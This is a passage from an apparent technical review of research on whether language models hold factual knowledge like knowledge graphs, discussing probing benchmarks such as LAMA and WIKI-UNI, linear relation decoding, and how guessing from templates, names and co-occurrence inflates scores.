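"Instance of" occurs 40 times in the Wikidata version of the questions. "Country", the next most frequent of the popular relations that Ranaldi and colleagues list, occurs 17 times. Because of this imbalance, they did not hide the relation, but the imbalance also makes some ?VO items easy. For example, any person is a valid subject for (___, instance of, human).

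The study tested models released in 2023 and 2024, and the team named testing newer ones as a next step. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the paired SV? and ?VO tests on models released in 2026, so the scores in the table shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

### Does the same knowledge turn up in queries?

For the second task, Ranaldi and colleagues gave each model the QALD questions and asked for SPARQL queries, varying how much help the prompt gave. The most helpful version listed the URIs and names of all the entities and relations the query needed. Another listed the URIs without names (for Wikidata only, since DBpedia's URIs are readable), and the hardest included no URIs. The score was F1, the overlap between the answers that the model's query returned and those that the reference query returned.

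When given URIs and names, GPT-4 scored 62.74 on Wikidata and 59.32 on DBpedia. Without URIs, it scored 25.14 and 29.09. The drop shows that identifiers were a large part of the difficulty. The scores without URIs are still evidence of reuse, because GPT-4 could only write those queries by recalling identifiers and putting them in the right places. However, a query scores 1 if both it and the reference query return nothing, so a faulty query can occasionally be marked correct.

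To see whether success at triples goes with success at queries, one can set the combined perfect score for triples beside the F1 for queries without URIs:

| Model | DBpedia, triples | DBpedia, queries | Wikidata, triples | Wikidata, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.96 | 29.09 | 27.29 | 25.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.54 | 9.29 | 19.90 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.50 | 24.87 | 9.45 | 4.20 |
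| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.79 | 13.94 | 14.52 | 13.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.41 | 5.93 | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.84 | 3.37 | 7.66 | 0.00 |

Apart from GPT-3.5, models with higher triple scores never have lower query scores on either graph. The reuse view predicts this, but it would also happen if stronger models were simply better at everything. GPT-3.5 is the exception on both graphs. It had the best combined triple score on DBpedia but wrote few correct queries. It also did badly on Wikidata even with all the URIs in the prompt (23.79), so its main problem was probably writing SPARQL.

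Ranaldi and colleagues also compared the two tasks question by question, counting an agreement when the model got both the triples and the query right or both wrong. Without URIs, agreements outnumbered disagreements for every model. With URIs in the prompt, disagreements were slightly more common, which fits the idea that models rely more on memory when the prompt doesn't help them.

But when a model mostly fails at both completing triples and writing queries, its results on the two tasks can often agree by chance. Suppose a model completes the triples for a quarter of the questions and, independently, writes correct queries for a quarter. It gets both right 1/16 of the time and both wrong 9/16, so the results agree on 62.5% of questions. GPT-4's Wikidata scores, 27% and 25%, are close to this case. More agreement than disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a link unless agreement is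 well above what the two scores imply by chance.

The team's other measure, positive agreement, is the share of correct queries for which the model had also passed the test of the relevant protoknowledge. Without URIs, GPT-3.5 reached 100%, though it had few correct queries to count. The figure for Llama 3 70B on Wikidata comes from three questions. The samples are larger for the lexical form, which matters when the prompt lists Wikidata codes without names. GPT-4 had identified the codes in 41 of its 50 correct queries, Llama 3 70B in 28 of 40 and Llama 3.1 70B in 15 of 27. These shares would show a link only if they were higher than the shares for failed queries, but the team computed the full comparison only for the topological form. Llama 3.1 70B also wrote 12 correct queries with codes that it had failed to identify on their own, perhaps because the question and the other codes gave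 it clues.

### The popularity claim, checked by hand

Ranaldi and colleagues report that correct completions tend to involve popular items, and they infer that models absorb the parts of a graph that are prominent on the web. Of the 40 triples that GPT-4 completed correctly, 27 were above the median popularity, as were 19 of 28 for GPT-3.5, 8 of 12 for Llama 3 70B and 7 of 11 for Llama 3.1 70B.

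If half of all the tested triples lie above the median and popularity makes no difference, each correct triple is as likely to fall above it as below. The chance of getting at least 27 of 40 is then

P(X ≥ 27) = Σₖ₌₂₇⁴⁰ C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.019

The same calculation gives 0.044 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for Llama 3 70B and 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B. So the pattern is fairly unlikely to be chance for the two GPT models, but it could easily be chance for the two Llama models. Because all four models answered the same questions, their results together are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

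The calculation also depends on half the triples falling on each side of the popularity threshold. The figures are shares of the correct answers, but the claim is about accuracy, the share of triples in each band that the model gets right. If the test had 100 triples, with 50 on each side, GPT-4's accuracy would be 54% above the threshold and 26% below it. If 68 of the 100 lay above the threshold, its accuracy would be about 40% on both sides, and popularity would make no difference. An uneven split is possible if the team took the median over individual items and then applied it to whole triples.

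The popularity measure also has a problem. It counts the triples that mention each item, then averages those counts across the items in a triple. Relations have far higher counts than entities. "Instance of" occurs in 118 million Wikidata triples, while the Netherlands occurs in about one million. Any triple with "instance of" therefore averages tens of millions, well above the median of 1.9 million, however obscure its subject. The comparison mostly separates common relations from rare ones, so it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 does better on famous people and places.

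### Relations as linear maps

Ranaldi and colleagues analysed only what the models wrote, but other evidence comes from models' internal computations. For each token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from the hidden state of a subject such as Miles Davis to the object "trumpet" given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the".

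Let s be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer and o the final state from which the model predicts the next token. The model computes o = F(s), where F is a complicated function that depends on the relation in the prompt. Near a particular subject s₀, calculus gives a simple approximation:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The team computed W and b for eight examples of a relation and averaged them. The averaged W underestimated the changes in o, so they multiplied it by a constant β greater than 1. Applying the resulting matrix and vector for "plays the instrument" to the hidden state of a new subject gives a predicted instrument.

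If a map for a relation gives the same answers as the full model, that strongly supports the reuse view, because the relation then operates on subjects much as it does in a graph. Researchers tested 47 relations on GPT-J, a next-token model with six billion parameters, using only facts that GPT-J could already complete. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects.

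They also ran the map backwards to change the model's answer. To make it say "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final states for "guitar" and "trumpet" and computed how the subject's state would have to move:

Δs = W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

Edits of this kind often changed the answer as intended, so for many relations the map captures something that GPT-J uses. In another experiment, the team stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking GPT-J to complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first for only 2% of these prompts, but when the team instead applied the map to the subject's hidden state, the true answer came first for 54%.

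The method failed on other relations. No linear method matched GPT-J on more than 6% of cases for "company CEO", even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Models evidently recall some facts in a way that a single linear map can't reproduce, so failing to find a map isn't evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Later work has made the maps look less like the relations in a graph. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Many maps worked on other relations, which they should not have done if each encoded only its own. The three maps for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with an accuracy of about 65% whichever one the team used. They concluded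 that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country connected with X". A knowledge graph has to distinguish a person's country of birth from their country of citizenship, and a map that returns whichever country is most closely connected with the person can't do that.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, reached a related conclusion with a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. A linear map agreed with the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They then tried to predict such differences without using the relation. They put each subject into the phrase "___ is known for", estimated from its hidden state which words the model was ready to produce, and checked how high the model's answer to the relation question ranked among them. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated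 at 0.74 with how well the linear map worked. A map for capitals may work well largely because a country's hidden state already makes the capital a likely output before the prompt mentions capitals.

Scores for the maps can also mislead because they cover only the first token of the answer. For the relation between people and their universities, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without identifying the institution. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) used a different method on properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, and found that the strength of the linear pattern varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

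### Triples the model chooses itself

In the SV? and ?VO tests, the researcher picks the triple. When Giordano and Razniewski prompted models to list all the facts they could about a subject, the models had to produce the relations as well as the objects. A model that could only complete familiar sentences might still do this, but it would have to produce the sentences itself and turn them into triples.

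Recent models do this with some success. GPT-5.4 had 84% precision and 26% recall, and DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, had 55% and 25%. In a smaller run with 200 subjects, the F1 of OpenAI's models rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, though not steadily (GPT-5 scored only 0.165). Earlier work that Giordano and Razniewski build on used a model to generate a whole graph. The researchers asked for triples about one entity, then about each new entity that appeared as an object, and so on. The resulting graph, GPTKB, has about 100 million triples on six million entities, but the researchers checked the accuracy of only a small sample.

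How much a model lists depends partly on how readily it answers. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest, while its recall rose from 17% to 31%. Recall in the main comparison, where none of the 20 models passed 35%, is therefore a poor measure of what the models have stored.

A model can also produce well-formed triples without knowing any facts about the subject. Giordano and Razniewski asked models for triples about 100 made-up entities, such as the "National Archive of Future Events", for which the right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 instead wrote 213 triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 617 about 91. GPT-5.4's 84% precision on real subjects is better evidence of knowledge, because invented details would seldom match the texts. However, that figure includes some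 easy triples, such as those stating what type of thing the subject is, which a model can often infer from the name.

### Whether the triples form a graph

A knowledge graph is more than a pile of triples. If Lisa Simpson is a sibling of Bart, then Bart is a sibling of Lisa, and if a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, a poodle is an animal. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether models respect such patterns. They built nine benchmarks from T-REx, the Wikidata facts behind most of LAMA, and scored related triples together. For a symmetric relation such as "sibling", the score is

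number of pairs with both triples right / number of pairs with at least one right

A model that held a fact and could use it in either direction would score 100%, but GPT-4 scored 38%. Some of the misses may have been true answers, since Bart also has a sister called Maggie, but relations with several correct answers are unlikely to explain all of the shortfall. GPT-4 averaged 23.8% over the nine benchmarks, while the best GPT models had reached 64% on LAMA. The team concluded that scoring triples one at a time overstates how well models capture the structure of a graph.

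Part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose a model gets any triple right with probability p, and its success on one triple tells us nothing about its success on another. The expected score for a pair is then

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

A model that gets half of all single triples right would score only 33%. The same effect lowers scores on the benchmark for paths, where GPT-4 scored 6.4%. Each path consists of two different facts, such as a singer's record label and the label's founder, and the team asked for them separately. A model that got 12% of the triples right and had no trouble connecting facts would also score 6.4%. GPT-4's low score therefore doesn't show that it couldn't follow a path, and a high SPS wouldn't show that a model can.

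Two other benchmarks test structure better because they count only the cases in which the model already has the supporting triples. In one, GPT-4 had completed two triples that together suggest a third, as "father" and "spouse" suggest "mother", and it supplied the third in 20% of these cases. In the other, which used subclasses, GPT-4 made the two-step link in 28.57% of the cases in which it had got both single steps right. That figure matches 2/7 to two decimal places, so there may have been very few such cases. The results are from 2023, and later models may do better.

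The most serious recent challenge to this view concerns whether the knowledge is reusable. If a model stores a fact once and uses it for any purpose, then after learning the fact it should be able to give it in any format it can otherwise handle. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on OLMo 3, whose developers released copies from many points in training. They put each of 230 triples, drawn from five relations including capitals and company headquarters, into six formats, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. For each fact and format, they found the point in training at which the model first answered reliably.

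Suppose a model can answer "What is the capital of France?" and can handle multiple-choice questions about other facts. If it stores the capital of France once, it should also get the multiple-choice question about it right. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to do so by the expected point in 47.9% of its 1,031 cases, and the 32-billion-parameter model failed in 50.3% of its cases. Some of these failures may reflect a half-learned format rather than a missing fact, because a model counted as able to handle a format if it was reliable on only a quarter of the facts. But failures remained common when the team changed the threshold for a reliable answer.

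Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of older OLMo and Gemma models that support one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries, they found small sets of components whose removal cut accuracy on the target fact and format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats changed by at most 8%. The search selected for sets with this property, so the result shows that such sets exist but not how much the formats also rely on shared components. It is evidence against the view that a model stores each fact as a single entry used to answer every question about it, as in a database.

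Facts that the model first learned to produce, for example by filling in a blank, generally carried over to the other formats, while facts that it first learned to recognise among given options often did not. SV? and ?VO tests require the model to produce the answer, so transfer from them should be better than the overall failure rate of about half suggests.

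## The view that correct completions come from guessing and word association

A model can complete "The native language of Jean Marais is ___" with "French" without knowing anything about Marais, a French actor. The wording alone calls for a language and makes some languages more probable than others. Jean is also a typical French name. If "Marais" often appears near "French" in the training text, the model can link the two words without learning what his native language was. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested each of these possibilities, mostly on BERT and similar masked models, and several concluded that LAMA scores were poor evidence of factual knowledge. Later work on larger models supports only part of that conclusion.

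### Answers from the template

In LAMA, the five most common objects under a relation cover 48% of its facts on average, so a model that favours common answers will often be right. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore built a second test, WIKI-UNI, in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. It has the same 41 relations and roughly as many facts, but every object under a relation is the answer equally often, and the top five cover only 7.8%.

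BERT-large's precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, where the correct answers are more evenly spread. The distribution of its own answers hardly changed, with the five most common covering 58% of the prompts on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. If it had been recalling facts, its answers should have spread out too.

To find out where the answers came from, the team hid the subject as well as the object. They changed "Steve Jobs was born in ___" to "___ was born in ___" and recorded the probability that BERT-large gave to each word in the second blank. Since the prompt names nobody, these probabilities, called the template's prior, depend only on the template's wording. In more than half of the relations, the prior had a correlation above 0.6 with the answers that BERT-large gave when the prompt included the subject.

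A strong prior can lead a model to wrong answers as well as correct ones. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) hid the subject in "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion", and BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. With the subject restored, it still answered "Christian" for Albanians and for Afghanistan, where LAMA's answers are "Muslim" and "Islam" respectively. BERT-base got both right after Xu and colleagues took its final internal state for the full prompt and subtracted its state for the prompt with the subject hidden.

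By 2021, other researchers had found templates that raised LAMA scores, some by mining text for phrases that link subjects to objects. Cao and colleagues compared these with the hand-written ones:

| Relation | Hand-written template | Precision (%) | Mined template | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | x used to work in y | 11.01 | x was born in y | 40.25 |
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.00 | x returned to y | 43.58 |
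| Instance of | x is a y | 30.15 | x is a small y | 52.60 |

The mined templates' priors fit the answers in LAMA better than those of the hand-written templates, but none of the mined templates expresses its relation better. The fit was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. For work location, the divergence fell from 19.07 with the hand-written template to 2.21 with "was born in". Some of the gain may still reflect knowledge, since many people work where they were born.

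Cao and colleagues concluded that masked models could not serve as reliable knowledge bases. Their results support that, but don't show that BERT-large had learned no facts. Always giving the most common object would have scored only 1.68% on WIKI-UNI, about a tenth of what BERT-large scored. WIKI-UNI also gives rare objects as much weight as common ones, and a model is less likely to have learned facts about rare ones, which may explain part of the drop from LAMA.

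In medicine, the evidence for recall was weaker. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, tested models on 49,000 biomedical triples from three sources. Their best model, trained on medical papers, put "headache" or "pain" first as a symptom of four different conditions. It got 8.25% right on one source and 2.99% on another, where always giving the most common object would have scored 9.67% and 11.13%. It beat that baseline only on triples from Wikidata, by 10.60% to 5.76%.

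### Answers of the right type

To answer "Paris is the capital of ___", a model has to work out that the blank needs a country and then pick the right one. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, asked how much skill the second step takes. They had BERT-base choose from a list of all the objects under the relation and compared it with a much simpler method.

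That method uses fastText, which learns a fixed list of numbers (a vector) for each word or word piece from the words around it. Unlike BERT, it gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The team took the vector q of the subject and chose the candidate c whose vector pointed in the most similar direction:

answer = the c with the largest (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

This formula leaves out the relation. Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna, but given the same list of cities, the method must return the same city for both questions. It still scored 41.2% on LAMA, compared with 39.6% for BERT-base, and it also beat a multilingual BERT in nine other languages.

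FastText needed a far larger vocabulary than BERT's to win. It scored 16.4% with 30,000 entries, about the size of BERT's vocabulary, and was still behind with 250,000 (37.7%). It moved just ahead with 500,000 (39.9%) and reached 41.2% with a million. Its good score did not come from repeating common answers, because when the team removed the facts whose answer was the most common object, fastText rose to 42.5% and BERT fell to 35.7%. The result suggests that a large part of LAMA needs only a link between two names, once someone has supplied the type of answer. Supplying the type is a real help to fastText, though, because it can't infer the type from the template, as BERT usually can.

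Cao and colleagues found that putting worked examples before a LAMA prompt also made BERT-large better at choosing the right type of answer, such as a city. The correct answer's rank among answers of that type rose or fell more or less at random. The improvement in type may explain part of the gain that Adolphs and colleagues reported from adding ten examples to each prompt.

### Answers from the subject's name

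In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT-base for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. A person who knew nothing about these actors might well make the same guesses from their names.

To measure how much such guessing helped, the team removed the LAMA questions whose answers could be guessed from the subject's name. One filter deleted every triple in which the object appears inside the subject's name, as in (Apple Watch, manufacturer, Apple). It removed 12% of all triples and 81% of those about manufacturers. Another filter covered people's names. For (Jean Marais, native language, French), the team had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then did the same with "Marais". If "French" was among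 the top three answers to either, they deleted the triple. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

On the remaining questions, a set called LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), BERT-base scored 20.2%, down from 29.2%, and BERT-large scored 23.0%, down from 30.6%. The filters also remove facts that BERT did know if the name suggests the right answer, so the drop doesn't measure how many answers were guesses. But the remaining questions don't seem to be much harder in themselves, because a version of BERT that received a vector for the person or thing in place of its name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

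### Answers from words that occur together

A model might wrongly answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born because the two names often appear in the same sentence. Counting how often they appear together can't establish that this is the reason. Paris and France appear together because Paris is the capital of France, and a model that had learned this fact would also answer "France". Because the fact causes both the word counts and the answer, the two would be correlated even if the model never relied on the counts.

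Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the two with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Simplified, the arrows run as follows:

- The facts of the world influence how often two names occur together.
- Facts, co-occurrence and the available ways of phrasing a relation influence which sentences people write.
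- The sentences make up the training text, which shapes the model.
- The model and the test prompt together determine the answer.

The graph shows which variables a researcher must hold fixed to isolate the effect of one of them. If Z stands for those variables, the effect of setting X to the value x is

P(answer | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(answer | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The "do" marks a value that someone sets, as in an experiment, rather than one they observe. With this formula, the team could estimate, without training a new model, what would happen if the training text were different.

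For co-occurrence, X is whether the object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Z is the number of sentences they share, grouped into five bands. The team compared each subject's most frequent partner with its second most frequent. The web browser Safari shares 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google", so both counts fall in the same band. The team also added prompts that keep the type of the answer but change the relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that relies on co-occurrence will tend to answer "Apple" to these too.

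The team tested two other possible influences in the same way, namely whether the exact sentence appears in the training text and whether the object is the one that occurs most often with the template. The table gives the effects in percentage points:

| Model | Exact sentence in training text | Object most frequent with the template | Object most frequent with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
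| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

When an object was the subject's most frequent partner, this thus made BERT-base about 18.5 points more likely to give it as the answer. A simulated model that always gave the correct answer showed an effect of only 0.23 points, so the method wasn't simply detecting knowledge of true facts. The effect varied greatly between relations. It was 57.6 points for "capital of" and almost zero for "occupation", averaged over 25 copies of BERT-base that started from different random settings.

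These estimates depend on the accuracy of the graph, which the team drew from their own understanding of the process. If the graph omits something that influences both the word counts and the answers, the estimates are off by an unknown amount. The findings also may not generalise to other models, because the retrained RoBERTa model relied more on the template than on the subject, although it had the same training text as BERT.

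### Adding "not", or a misleading word

If a model relies on word association, small words that change a sentence's meaning should have little effect on its completions. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's prompts. BERT-large's top prediction was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___".

They also put a misleading word, a "misprime", in front of prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly. "Birds can ___" became "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT-large switched from "fly" to "talk". In one version the misprime was a random word, and in a harder one it was a wrong answer that the model had already ranked highly. A further version placed 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", between that wrong answer and the prompt. These are the results for LAMA's Wikidata facts, in per cent:

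| Relations | Same first answer after adding "not" | Answers lost, random word | Answers lost, tempting wrong answer | Answers lost, wrong answer 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 22.7 | 12.7 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Many-to-one | 45.0 | 22.1 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Many-to-many | 54.2 | 26.6 | 58.7 | 43.9 |

BERT-large did best on the one-to-one relations, as it had on the original LAMA. On another set of LAMA facts, about places of birth, the misleading wrong answer made it miss 99.5% of those it had previously got right.

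Ignoring "not" is a serious fault in a store of facts, but the prompts were partly unfair, because nearly every city correctly completes "Marais was not born in ___" and BERT could not decline to answer. The misprime results are also ambiguous. Words in ordinary text often recur soon after they are used, so training rewards a model for repeating "talk". The model may still have learned the fact, even if a misprime easily changes its answer. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model on an artificial language with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorised the sentences it saw but got only about 20% of new ones right. After further training on labelled true and false sentences, it classified new ones perfectly, so BERT's architecture did not prevent it from learning negation.

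### How much larger models still guess

Larger models recall more facts but still guess. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study fact recall. They judged that 510 of the answers probably came from shortcuts such as relying on the subject's name. They also found 365 facts whose subjects were so obscure that GPT-2 XL had probably not memorised the facts. The two groups may overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

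The team then collected clean examples of each kind of answer from GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and treated the rest as guesswork. To get examples of shortcuts, they asked about invented people, since no model can have memorised facts about them. To get examples of exact recall, they kept confident, correct answers about well-known subjects whose names and templates gave no clue to the answer.

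They found 191 facts of the last kind for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. But Llama 2 13B also gave thousands of confident answers about people who don't exist. The team chose the samples to be clear cases, so the samples can't show what share of a model's ordinary answers comes from each source.

The models also processed the three kinds of answer differently. The researchers scrambled the subject in the prompt, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the original answer. For exact recall, the important states were in the middle layers at the last word piece of the subject. For guesses, they were in late layers at the end of the prompt, and for answers based on shortcuts, no single position stood out. A small classifier that saw only these patterns distinguished between the three kinds of answer and ordinary text that states no fact with 72% to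 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers mixed the three kinds in equal parts, the average pattern resembled the one for exact recall. Earlier researchers who studied all correct answers together could therefore have missed the guesses.

Results from Xu and colleagues allow a comparison between BERT and a larger model, Llama 2 7B, on the tests above. With hand-written templates, BERT-base's score fell from 37.1% on LAMA to 27.2% on the questions with unhelpful names, a loss of about a quarter. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 51.9% to 46.7%, a loss of a tenth. The comparison may favour Llama, because the filter removes names that help BERT, and other names may help Llama.

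Llama 2 7B still did much worse on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, scoring 27.5%. Removing the template's influence lowered its LAMA score to 48.4% and raised its WIKI-UNI score to 31.9%, which closed only about a third of the gap. The rest is probably because WIKI-UNI's facts are harder. The same correction closed about half the gap for BERT-base, so the template seems to matter less for the larger model. Wording also seems to matter less for the Llama 2 models in at least one case. When Wiland and colleagues replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", BERT-base's accuracy dropped by about 80%, but the Llama 2 models' accuracy did not.

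Evidence from after 2024 is less direct. *NameBERT* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,041 questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o got 33.6% right, and its wrong names suggested a mix of nationalities similar to that of the right ones. Plausible guesses would produce this pattern, but a match between the overall distributions doesn't show that the individual guesses were plausible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined about 60% of the questions, which BERT could not do under LAMA. Models don't yet decline reliably, though, as GPT-5.4's triples about invented subjects showed. None of these results shows how often the strongest models of late 2026 guess their way to a correct completion.

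### Correcting a score for guesses

Completion tests can limit the effect of guessing by spreading the answers evenly, as WIKI-UNI and BEAR do, so that a model scores almost nothing by always giving the same answer. The template's prior is therefore unlikely to explain Llama 2 13B's high score on BEAR. BEAR also leaves out subjects whose names overlap with the answer.

Another way to guard against guessing and word association is to use wrong options that are hard to rule out. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) gave models one right answer and four wrong ones. For a capital, the hard wrong options included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. For a birthplace, they were cities in the region that the person's name suggested. A model trained on English text and code scored 68.8% when the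 wrong options were random and 55.2% when they were hard. The same model, trained on no Persian data, scored 31.4% and 26.0% on the same facts in Persian. Chance was 20%, so even with hard options, a model that couldn't read the question scored above chance. The models had only 572 million parameters, and the scores of larger ones may fall less when the options are hard.

The third approach is to measure how well the template scores by itself and subtract that from the model's score. Xu and colleagues measured this by hiding the subject, finding the model's top-ranked answer, and giving that answer to every question under the relation. For a ?VO test, a researcher would instead hide the object and find which subject the model ranks highest.

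BERT-base scored a = 49.4% on LAMA with templates that software had tuned on other facts, and the templates alone scored g = 16.47%. The simplest correction is to subtract g from a, which gives 32.9%. This is the minimum share of all questions that the model got right and the templates alone would have got wrong.

Subtraction is too harsh if the model also knew some of the facts that the template happened to get right. Suppose instead that the model knows a share c of the facts and gives the template's favourite answer for all the others. If the favourite is right equally often among known and unknown facts, then

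a = c + (1 − c) × g, so c = (a − g) / (1 − g) = (0.494 − 0.1647) / (1 − 0.1647) ≈ 39.4%

Here are both corrections for the tuned and the hand-written templates, in per cent:

| Template | Raw score | Template alone | After subtraction | After the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 49.4 | 16.5 | 32.9 | 39.4 |
| Hand-written | 37.1 | 5.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Lead of the tuned template | 12.3 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

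The formula is rough here, because it should apply to each relation separately and these are averages over 41 relations. But under either correction, the tuned template loses at least half of its lead. Xu and colleagues' method, which subtracts internal states, left a lead of 1.7 points.

Averaging over several templates also weakens the prior. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) replaced the subject with meaningless tokens in prompts for "instance of". Under the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", a masked model gave "science" a probability of 52.79%. Averaged over all the templates for the relation, the probability was 8.30%.

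None of these corrections removes guesses that depend on the subject. Hiding "Jean Marais" also hides the French name, so the baseline doesn't correct for a model that guesses from it. Hard wrong options don't help either, because the name suggests the right answer. The researcher has to include people like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose names suggest the wrong one. The baseline also misses co-occurrence, since a model can't use how often "Malta" and "Valletta" appear together when "Malta" isn't in the prompt. FastText would be a better baseline for that, but it can be too strict. The two names appear together largely because one is the capital of the other, so discounting every answer that fastText gets right would also discount real knowledge.

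Asking about the same subject under two relations partly controls for word association. If a model relies only on the link between Dante and one city, it will give that city as both his birthplace and his place of death. If it correctly answers "Florence" and "Ravenna", it must be using the relation, though it could still be completing two memorised sentences.

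## The view that completion tests undercount what models know

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a poor prompt can hide a fact the model has learned. In their example, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel" and ranked the right answer, "Microsoft", second. Given "DirectX is created by ___", it ranked "Microsoft" first. The test would mark the first completion wrong and the second right, although "Microsoft" had a probability of about 11% both times. Its rank changed because the probability of "Intel" fell from 35% to 10%.

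### The lower bound and its weak point

When Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, they treated its scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a template can miss a fact that the model has learned. For some relations, they found other templates that scored better or worse than their own. They compared this with querying a knowledge graph, which has a single identifier for each relation. If the identifier is "works-for" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the graph returns nothing even though it contains the fact.

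They also found that BERT ranked the right object first for only about a third of the Wikidata facts, but among its top ten tokens for about 60%. Some of these near misses may be facts that BERT had partly learned. Others show only that BERT predicted the right type of answer, since any list of ten common languages will include most people's native language.

The lower bound also depends on correct completions coming from knowledge rather than guesses. Suppose a model knows 40% of the facts and a template brings out 80% of those, so that it recalls c = 32%. If it guesses on the rest and a fraction g of those guesses are right, its score is a = c + (1 − c) × g. When g is 5%, the score is 35.4%, which is still below 40%. When g is 20%, the score is 45.6%, and the test overstates what the model knows. The missed facts and correct guesses cancel out when g is about 12%.

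Jiang and colleagues tried to tighten the bound by using many wordings. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact and turned the words linking them into templates. They also produced paraphrases by translating templates into German and back. Then they chose the best template for each relation by testing it on Wikidata facts outside LAMA. This raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining templates took BERT-base to 39.6%. For each candidate object y, the team added up its log-probabilities under the different templates tᵢ, with weights wᵢ learned from the outside facts:

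score(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ × log P(y | subject, tᵢ)

However, searching for high-scoring templates also favours ones that steer the model towards common answers, as Cao and colleagues found with "was born in" for people's place of work. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested how far such a search can raise scores. They replaced the words of each template with vectors and adjusted the vectors until BERT-base did well on other facts under the same relation. With the resulting prompts, which don't correspond to any sentence, BERT-base scored 48.6% on LAMA.

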